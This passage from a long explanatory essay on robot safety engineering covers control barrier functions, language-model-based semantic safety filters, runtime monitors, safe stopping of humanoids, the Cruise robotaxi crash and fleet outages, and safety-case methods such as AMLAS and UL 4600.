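The monitor on the landing gives the model full control until the brake takes over. A safety filter can intervene more gradually, often by using a control barrier function. Engineers define a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in situation x. It is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

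dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a constant the engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink by at most α times its current size per second, so the robot has to slow down as it nears the boundary.

If a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, its margin at distance d is h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v and the person at speed w, the margin changes at a rate of −(v + w), so the condition becomes

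v ≤ α(d − 0.5) − w

The table shows the results for α = 1 per second.

| Distance | Person's speed towards the robot | Robot's highest permitted approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.6 m/s | −0.6 m/s (it must back away) |

If the person stands still and the robot always approaches as fast as the filter allows, a margin of 1 m shrinks to 0.37 m after one second, 0.14 m after two and 0.05 m after three. The margin follows e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts on the safe side of the boundary stays there. Mathematicians call this property forward invariance.

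The filter replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one. If the model commands the robot to approach a person at 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged when the robot is 1.5 m away and reduces the speed to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away. The filter doesn't restrict movement away from the person.

A larger α lets the robot work faster but requires stronger brakes. To stay within the limit as it approaches someone who is standing still, the robot must be able to slow down at α²h. With a margin of 1 m, that is 1 m/s² for α = 1 and 4 m/s² for α = 2. If the brakes are too weak for this, the formula allows speeds from which the robot can't slow down in time.

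The case of the walking person is also harder than it looks in the table. If the person keeps coming at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away faster and faster, at 1.2 m/s after one second and eventually at almost the person's speed. A robot that can reverse at only 1 m/s would have no permitted command left after about half a second, and one with a wall directly behind it would have none from the start. Engineers must decide in advance what the robot does when it has no permitted command.

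### When the input is wrong

The formula also depends on an accurate position for the person. If the detector misses someone 1.5 m away, the nearest object it reports might be a wall at 6 m. The filter then calculates a margin of 5.5 m and a limit of 5.5 m/s, so it allows full speed towards the person. Every command satisfies the inequality, so the log shows no violation. Engineers therefore still have to justify the network that detects people, even though they no longer need to verify the model that plans the movement.

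In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a filter works with imperfect input. Their system, AEGIS, adds one to the vision-language-action model π0.5. One AI model names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and another finds it in the camera image. Software then uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around the obstacle. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.

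The test had 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. The robot also completed 68.1% of its tasks, up from 50.9%, partly because it knocked over fewer objects that then got in its way. The filter's calculation took less than 2% of the time needed for each command.

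Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the software has chosen the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. Yet 22% of the runs included a collision. The software sometimes chose the wrong object or misjudged its position. It also discarded the outermost fifth of the measured points as noise, which could make the ellipsoid too small. The filter protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could still hit something.

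Avoiding an obstacle sometimes moved the arm to positions rare in π0.5's training data, such as high above the table. The model could then behave erratically and fail to finish its task.

A safety filter's guarantee therefore covers only the hazards that h represents, and it holds only with correct input, enough time and a working backup. A filter that measures only distance can keep an arm from hitting a laptop but would let it carry a full cup of water over the keyboard.

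### Safeguards that reason about meaning

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for hazards like the cup. They give a language model the names of the objects on a table and of the object in the robot's gripper, and ask it questions such as whether it is unsafe to hold the cup above the laptop, whether the robot may tilt the cup, and whether it should take extra care near the books. Software turns the answers into limits on movement. "Not above the laptop" becomes a forbidden column of space over the laptop, and "take extra care" makes the robot approach a boundary more slowly. If the robot is holding a dry sponge, it may pass over the laptop.

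The team tested the filter on a Franka arm, which people steered by remote control in 40 runs. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke a rule 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that prevented only collisions. With the new filter, it broke no rules in any run.

The last result shows that the filter enforced its rules, but not that the rules were right, because the language model had generated them. When the team tested the model separately against a set of more than 50 correct rules, it found 99% of them, but only 60% of the rules it generated were correct. The team had adjusted its questions on this set until the results were good enough, so the model may do worse on other objects. The filter also needed a map made in advance from 50 to 200 images, and it assumed that nothing moved except the robot and the object it held.

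CORE, which the four-legged robot used, doesn't need a map. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model uses the camera image to write rules such as "stay away from the area around the wet-floor sign". A second model marks the sign in the image, and software transfers the forbidden area to a floor grid with 20 cm cells. A control barrier function then keeps the robot out of that area.

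The team gave robots some goals that were safe to reach and others that led them into danger, such as past a line of traffic cones.

| Safeguard | Unsafe runs prevented | Safe runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only (simulation) | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Rules written before the run (simulation) | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| CORE (simulation) | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE (real four-legged robot) | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

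An ordinary filter was useless against these hazards because nothing physically blocked the way. CORE did much better. It failed four times on the real robot, once because an overcautious rule blocked a safe route and three times because of misrecognised objects or misplaced boundaries.

But these safeguards give up much of what made Simplex attractive. On the landing, engineers had to trust a comparison of two numbers, whereas CORE requires them to trust a model with 27 billion weights to write the right rules and another model to find the right objects. CORE still has a part that someone can prove correct, but the failures occurred outside it.

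CORE is also slow. Its AI model takes about 4.1 seconds to write its rules, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about 4 m. The guarantee assumes that the software identifies a dangerous area before the robot enters it. In two of the three failures in simulation, the model wrote the right rule too late. A four-second delay may be acceptable for a stationary hazard, such as a wet floor marked by a sign, but not for a toddler who runs into the kitchen.

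Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that the robot would stay out of danger on at least 90% of its trips if their estimate of how often the software detects hazards is right. The 28 successes in 30 unsafe simulated runs are consistent with this. If a robot made one such trip an hour and failed on one in ten, its failure rate would be 100,000 times the limit for PL d.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

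A monitor can also estimate whether the AI is likely to work properly in the current conditions. If a network learned to detect people in clear weather, for example, a monitor could slow the machine when fog appears, before the network misses anyone.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents such a monitor for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works back to conditions that make it more likely, such as fog, rain and poor light. A statistical model then combines measurements of these conditions with evidence about the network's training and testing to calculate how much confidence to place in the network at that moment.

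This covers only conditions that someone has listed and the car can measure, and the limits themselves need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to generate rules for when the car is within its limits, but two of the rules contradict each other. In certain light and visibility, driving at 60 km/h without rain is outside the limits under one rule and within them under the other.

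Other monitors measure how unusual an input is instead of checking it against a list of conditions. Engineers could use a program to score 1,000 ordinary images from the bench, then set the alarm at a score that only ten of them exceed. About 1% of new ordinary images would then trigger it. This method, called conformal prediction, controls how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but it doesn't show how many dangerous images the monitor catches. A harmless mug with a strange pattern might trigger the alarm, while a dangerous combination of a lamp, a cord and a glass pitcher might not, because all three objects are familiar.

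"Unfamiliar" is even harder to define for a model trained on much of the internet. Sinha and colleagues point out that robot makers can rarely inspect such a model's training data. A standard way to detect uncertainty is to train several models and check whether they agree, but this takes too much computing power for very large ones. Conformal prediction takes less because engineers can add it to a finished model.

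### Guardrails or safer training?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training the model itself to act safely can't be enough. Serious accidents are rare in training data, and a well-trained model can still fail in a new situation. If training is the only protection, nothing stops the robot from carrying out the model's unsafe commands.

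One proposal uses two separate checks, or gates. A decision gate examines the robot's plan and can reject it or ask the user, for instance if the plan would put a hot pan on a wooden table. An action gate examines each motor command just before the robot carries it out and enforces limits such as distance. Neither gate should share weights or training goals with the model it checks, because it might then make the same mistakes.

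The case for training is that a model can plan for safety from the start and choose a route that no filter has to correct. It can also use everything it has learned about the objects around it, while a filter uses only what its designers put into h. π0.5 behaved erratically after AEGIS had moved the arm out of the way, which shows what can happen when a filter pushes a model into situations that its training didn't cover.

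*SafeDojo* (2026) compares both approaches on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. SafeDojo trains a robot model inside a second AI model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement. The training rewards completed tasks and penalises predicted contact with obstacles. SafeVLA, an earlier method, also penalises unsafe behaviour but doesn't use a predictive model. The table shows the results with obstacles close to the target.

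| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completed tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| SafeVLA training | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo training | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

SafeDojo did best overall, but about one in six of its completed tasks still involved a collision. With the filter, the share of completed tasks involving a collision was lowest, but the robot completed far fewer tasks. The same filter had increased the number of completed tasks in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The two comparisons used different robot models, and each was run by a team testing its own method, so neither shows which approach is better in general. They suggest that a filter can help one model and hinder another.

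Training methods are improving. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a model to pursue its task when that is safe and to focus on recovery near danger. It reports an average safety cost (a running total of unsafe behaviour) 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. But a lower average does not limit how unsafely the robot might behave in a new kitchen.

For hazards that a robot can measure directly, such as its speed and force, Kim and colleagues have the better argument. Engineers can specify a limit, test it without knowing anything about the model, and keep it when the model changes. Training can then reduce how often the filter has to intervene.

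Their argument is weaker for hazards that depend on meaning, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues note that a safeguard for a robot with many abilities may need an equally broad understanding, so the decision gate would probably have to be another large model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, so a second model might catch only some of the first one's errors. For these hazards, neither training nor guardrails can yet guarantee safety, and a robot maker would do well to use both.

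### The cost of needless stops

A safeguard could prevent every accident by never letting the robot move, so its false alarms matter as well as its misses. If a monitor at the bench wrongly stops 1% of the 400 handovers in a shift, it interrupts the work four times. Suppose one handover in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 90% of those. Over 10,000 handovers, or 25 shifts, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. A worker who has restarted the arm after 100 false alarms may not check the next one carefully.

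Household robots could ask their owners for help instead of stopping, but that has a similar drawback. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks too often can overwhelm the people supervising it, and that waiting for an answer causes delays.

False alarms also add up across safeguards. If five monitors each independently stop 1% of handovers by mistake, the arm stops about 20 times per shift. Engineers can set each monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it will then usually miss more real dangers.

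Kim and colleagues propose coordinating the safeguards instead. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while holding the pan. Under the proposal, the decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could keep it far enough from the child. The action gate would increase the minimum distance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m because of the heat, slow the robot down and send it to a more distant part of the counter.

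This would probably be safer than freezing, but Kim and colleagues present it as an illustration and did not test it. It also complicates the safeguards. The action gate would need to detect that the pan is hot and that the person is a child, and determine whether a safe route exists while both are moving. Engineers would also have to verify the two gates together, because the decision gate would now approve some plans that are safe only if the action gate works.

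## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

A safeguard that stops a robot helps only if the robot is safe once stopped. Machine safety mostly assumes that a machine does no harm once its power is off. Ding and colleagues call such a machine "fail-passive". The arm at the bench fits this assumption well, because springs clamp its brakes shut when the current stops and hold it still without power or software.

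EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens | At the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | The contactors open and the brakes clamp |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a stop, then lose power | The arm slows down under control, then the contactors open |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a stop and keep their power | The motors hold the arm still |

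If a 35 kg walking humanoid robot loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 200 J. In the spring model behind the contact limits, a chest may absorb only about 1.6 J in a brief impact.

### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Ding and colleagues tested how far the conventional safety argument extends to such a robot. In a 3 m by 1.5 m cell, their Unitree G1 EDU walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sent a stop command by radio. The robot then had to halt and stay standing until a person allowed it to restart.

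Engineers can calculate the failure rate of this chain in the usual way up to where the command leaves the controller. But the last link is the maker's balancing software instead of a pair of contactors, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. Without that number, engineers cannot assign a performance level to the whole chain, however good the curtain and controller are.

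The robot's halt doesn't fit clearly into the stop categories either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off, which would make the G1 collapse. As long as the G1 stands and balances, its halt looks more like category 2.

The team cut the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its network cable, and stopping the controller. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one of every five stops would still have a 7% chance of passing all 12.

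The response to a broken beam takes longer than it would for a fixed arm.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| The signal enters the controller | 4–10 ms |
| The controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| The command travels by radio | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |
| Total at worst | about 1.1 s |

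A person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1.76 m in 1.1 seconds. The cell is only 1.5 m deep, so if the curtain stood at its edge, someone could walk in and reach the robot anywhere in the cell before it stopped. A curtain like the one at the bench adds 128 mm to the distance to allow for a reaching hand. The robot adds about 0.3 m if it is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s and slows evenly during the last second. The total is about 2.2 m, compared with 608 mm for the fixed arm that stops in 0.3 seconds.

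Even this may be too short. The slowest of the 12 trials took 1.3 seconds, in which a person covers 2.08 m. If the radio link fails, the watchdog can take up to 192 milliseconds to time out. Faster electronics would help only a little, because the robot's movement accounts for about 90% of the worst-case response time to a broken beam. Ding and colleagues instead limit the distance by restricting where the robot walks and how fast.

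### Why the robot can't simply stop harder

A simple model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its mass at height h above the foot it stands on. If the mass moves forward at speed v, it comes to rest above the foot only if the foot is ahead of it by

x = v √(h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.7 m and a speed of 0.8 m/s, x is about 0.21 m. If the foot is closer than that, the robot tips forward over it.

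Suppose the stop command arrives while one leg is in the air and the toe of the standing foot is only 0.1 m ahead of the robot's centre of mass. In this model, the robot can't come to rest on that foot, so it has to finish the step and put the other foot further forward. If both feet are on the ground with one well ahead, it can stop sooner. The stopping time therefore depends on the phase of the step, and the separation distance has to allow for the worst phase.

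Braking harder can make a fall more likely. The ground holds the robot's feet back while its upper body keeps moving, as happens to a standing passenger when a bus brakes sharply. Ding and colleagues point out that if the robot stops too abruptly, its balancing software may be unable to correct for it, and the stop can cause the fall it was supposed to prevent.

The danger also continues after the robot has stopped. An open contactor stays open without further control, but a standing humanoid has to keep balancing, possibly right next to the person who broke the beam. A software fault or a failed sensor could still make it fall, so Ding and colleagues also want physical protection against falls.

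### Stopping with a full cup

Robots that don't walk can have this problem too. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Franka arm carried water. When the controller didn't account for the liquid's movement, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. With a controller that allowed for the sloshing, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5.3°.

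If the water were hot and someone walked towards the arm, the gentle stop would have to start when the person was about 22 cm farther away, because a person covers that distance in the extra 0.14 seconds. The robot would also have to account for whether the cup was full, because a stopping time measured with an empty cup would be too short.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define approved "exit states" for actions that the robot might have to abandon. If interrupted, a kitchen robot might let go of a pan that is still on the stove, but set a lifted pan down on a heatproof surface. Engineers can then interrupt the robot at random moments and check whether it takes the approved exit. Defining exits in advance suits a factory robot with a fixed set of tasks, but a household robot that accepts any instruction would have to work out many of its exits for itself.

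### The car that moved again

A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Designers of automated cars therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. To reach it, the car may have to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the definition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk.

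On 2 October 2023, such a manoeuvre badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in a Nissan first hit her as she crossed against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman used the investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
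| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the taxi |
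| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. The investigators found no hardware or software fault. The manoeuvre ended early because the software detected wheel slip, which showed only that the car wasn't moving properly. Without that check, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

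Cruise estimated that its software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury in this way once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so driving experience alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. By then the company had lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials, but the company didn't point it out to its main regulators at those meetings. Cruise has since ceased operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume*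 (2025), the US road safety agency's record of its investigation.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks the road. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait could have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian. Koopman also suggests that the car may have moved hastily because Cruise had faced intense criticism for stranded cars that kept blocking traffic.

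### Hundreds of cars stopping at once

Waiting for help works less well when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections. Waymo said that cars unsure how to proceed ask remote staff for a "confirmation check", and that a backlog of requests had built up (Hoodline, 2025). If 500 cars each needed a one-minute check and 20 people were answering, the last car would wait 25 minutes.

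Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also took down mobile networks, and that hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or a fire.

A larger fault affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries, and says the suspected failure triggered safety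 stops. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports.

Stopping may have been reasonable for each car individually, but a safety analysis of a single car can easily miss what happens when a shared cause stops the whole fleet. Household robots that depend on one data centre could have the same problem. If a maker had 100,000 of them in use and 1% were holding something hot or heavy when the data centre failed, 1,000 robots would have to put down their loads without its help.

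### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could avoid some of these situations if it could predict when it wouldn't be able to stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to make this prediction for a G1 humanoid that carries an object from a conveyor to another place. They first chose a fixed stopping routine, which brings the robot to a balanced stance with its arms in a set position. A state counts as safe if the routine would probably get the robot there without a fall or a collision.

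The team recorded the robot's states as it worked, copied them into a simulator, and triggered a stop from each one. It then trained the network on the results. In later rounds, the team sampled more states from the parts of the task where the network made mistakes, which cut the data needed for similar accuracy by more than 40%.

On five new runs of the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The states were labeled safe or unsafe using the simulator, so these figures don't show how often the real robot would have stopped safely. In a separate simulated test, higher floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states the network caught from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over the edges of its feet in ways missing from the training data.

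Most of the unsafe states in the simulated task involved collisions rather than loss of balance. The legs were still, but the arms hit something on their way to the set position because the stopping routine ignored the surroundings. Nearly three in ten states were unsafe, mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A robot that halted before every such state might never finish the task. I therefore think the network is mainly useful as a design tool, because it shows engineers where the stopping routine needs work. They could, for example, make the robot draw its arms back from the conveyor first.

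Sun and colleagues go further and argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2, because a stricter setting catches more than 99% of unsafe states. But that setting passes only 62% of safe ones. The argument also uses the wrong scale. A 99% success rate can correspond to SIL 2 for a function needed at most once a year, but this robot enters unsafe states far more often. If it entered ten an hour and the monitor missed 1% of them, the monitor would miss one every ten hours. Not every miss would hurt someone, but SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Three of the Siemens researchers behind the monitor also co-wrote the study by Ding and colleagues, which concludes that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

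### Always keeping a way out

Another approach, which Tsai and colleagues describe, is to use a safety filter that plans each movement together with an escape from it. Like the monitor on the landing, the filter allows a movement only if the robot can still reach safety afterwards. But it looks for a new escape before each short movement rather than relying on one fixed backup. If it finds none, the robot carries out the previous escape.

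Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup past a doorway and needs 0.87 seconds to stop gently. Someone who walks out at 1.6 m/s covers 1.39 m in that time, so the robot has to pass further away than that or slow down beforehand. At half the speed, with the same gentle braking, it stops in 0.44 seconds and the person covers only 0.70 m. Slowing down delays the delivery, but it lets the robot avoid hitting someone without braking hard enough to spill the drink.

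An escape plan, like other safeguards, depends on correct information. Cruise's taxi had one too, and chose it based on wrong information about the collision. Escaping one danger can also create another, so the software has to check the plan against every hazard, not just the one that triggered it.

Changing the machine is often easier. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power makes the robot's body fail-passive again, and a lid on the cup does much the same for the drink. Engineers prefer such design changes anyway. They are less useful where people want a robot with legs, for instance on stairs.

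### A standard for robots that balance

According to BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance. The planned ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its subject as legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A second part will cover complete installations.

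ISO listed the document as a committee draft in June 2026, with committee consultation under way. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put publication around mid-2028. The standard could settle how makers should test a controlled halt and what evidence they need for the balancing software, but each maker will still have to justify the missing failure rate for its own robot.

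The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid that serves hot drinks at home. China may regulate humanoids sooner. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes government plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. The government is taking comments until 9 December on whether to write them.

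## What do safety arguments and the law accept in place of proof?

Someone has to decide whether people may work next to these machines, even though nobody has established how often a humanoid's balancing software fails or can prove that a network will detect every hand. Engineers often base the decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. European law relies mostly on the maker to assess the risks, document the assessment and sign a declaration. For some learned components, an outside body also has to check the work.

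### A safety case for the bench

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the arm at the bench has two learned components. An AI planner works out how to pick brackets from a cluttered tray and bring them to the worker. A neural network judges from camera images whether the worker has hold of the bracket, so that the gripper doesn't open just because the bracket has caught on the pump. The top claim might be that when this arm hands these brackets to trained adults at this bench, the risk of injury is tolerable. That claim would not cover a visitor or a heavier bracket. Engineers then divide the top claim into smaller claims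 that they can support.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops or slows down before anyone can reach it | Measured stopping time, distance to the light curtain, calculated failure rate | The brakes may wear between inspections |
| Contact during handover stays within the force and pressure limits | Contact measurements with the heaviest and sharpest bracket, monitored speed limit | A supplier may change the bracket's edge |
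| The AI planner can't interfere with the stop or the speed limit | Separate computers, tests with deliberately dangerous commands | The safety controller may have an undiscovered flaw |
| The gripper doesn't drop a bracket on anyone | 3,000 handovers without an early release | The worker may wear new gloves |

The third sub-claim saves the most work because the engineers don't have to show that the planner moves the arm safely. The fourth is the weakest. By the 3/λ rule, 3,000 handovers without an early release show only that the rate of early releases is below about one in 1,000. At 400 handovers per shift, the gripper could still drop a bracket every two and a half shifts. The engineers could test for much longer, or they could put a shelf under the handover point to keep brackets off people's feet. The shelf is better because the claim then no longer depends on the network.

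The engineers also have to argue that these four sub-claims are enough, meaning that the hazard list has no important gaps. Their evidence is that competent people searched for hazards with a method such as STPA. This evidence is fairly convincing for a robot at a bench but much less so for one in a kitchen.

### What AMLAS requires of a learned component

If there were no room for a shelf, the engineers would have to justify the network itself. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces part of the safety case.

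| Stage | What the engineers do | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | State what the component does, where it works and which safety requirement depends on it | The gripper must not open unless a worker has hold of the bracket |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate this into measurable performance and robustness | At most one false "held" result in 10,000 images, with any glove and lighting used at the plant |
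| 3. Data | Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep some back for verification | Include hands that are close to the bracket but not holding it |
| 4. Model learning | Choose and train the model, and record the reasons for each choice | Explain the choice of network and confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | Have people outside the development team test the model on data the developers haven't seen | A second team photographs other workers and gloves |
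| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the whole system and monitor the assumptions behind it | The gripper stays closed if the image is too dark or has frozen |

Engineers may have to go back to an earlier stage. For example, if the second team finds that the network mistakes a dangling sleeve for a hand, the developers may need new data or a requirement that covers sleeves.

AMLAS partly makes up for the network's missing specification by giving reviewers a record of decisions they can dispute. For example, a reviewer can ask why the data include only winter gloves. But the engineers can check whether the data are complete only against their own description of the surroundings, and they must choose and defend the limit of one in 10,000 themselves.

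### What UL 4600 adds

AMLAS deals with one component, whereas the American standard UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its use after sale. Koopman led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020. The standard lists many topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a number of test miles. Herd and Heinemann (2026) write in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that, under UL 4600, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data.

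The standard also introduced safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody was hurt. Lagging indicators count bad outcomes, such as dropped brackets. Leading indicators, such as the share of images in which the network has low confidence, give earlier warning. If that share rose from 1% to 6% on the day the new gloves arrived, the plant could investigate before the gripper dropped anything. This wouldn't help if the network were wrong about the new gloves with high confidence.

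Such monitoring matters more for AI than for most machines because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. After such an update, the safety case would no longer accurately describe the robot in use.

### Arguing that a machine rejects dangerous instructions

Earlier methods for learned components didn't cover machines that take instructions from users. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two patterns, or reusable templates for part of a safety case, for cars driven by vision-language-action models. One is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both are needed because a car could satisfy the first by rejecting every instruction, which would make it useless.

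The team extended the car industry's usual hazard analysis. For each of nine driving situations, such as overtaking or reversing, analysts consider what would happen if the car followed a dangerous instruction and what should happen after a safe one. For example, the instruction "reverse" may be safe in an empty car park but deadly when a pedestrian is behind the car.

The team used the approach to build a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe, but the stated context is a simulator, so the argument doesn't extend to real roads. The patterns still show what evidence someone would need. A household robot would need the same two claims, but its maker would find it much harder to divide housework into nine situations.

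### Updating confidence during use

A conventional safety case doesn't show how much an assessor should trust it after a bad week. Herd and Heinemann propose a way to calculate this. They assign each claim three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

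uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then raised the uncertainty because the test data might be flawed.

While the simulated car drives, a monitor checks ten images at a time. An image counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method adds the new observations to the old ones, then penalizes any violations by moving some belief to disbelief.

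Suppose two of the ten images are violations. Adding all ten to the original test figures would leave the belief at about 0.955, because ten is a small number compared with 2,440 cones. The disbelief from the ten images alone is 2/12, or one sixth. If the penalty moves one sixth of the belief to disbelief, the belief drops to about 0.80. Ten images without a violation would raise the belief only slightly.

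This makes the number a good alarm, but it no longer estimates how often the network finds cones. Because of the threshold, a network that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never trigger a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. Images without any cones also raise confidence. And the monitor can identify missed cones only because the simulator supplies the right answers, which a car on a real road wouldn't have.

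### Bias and invented numbers

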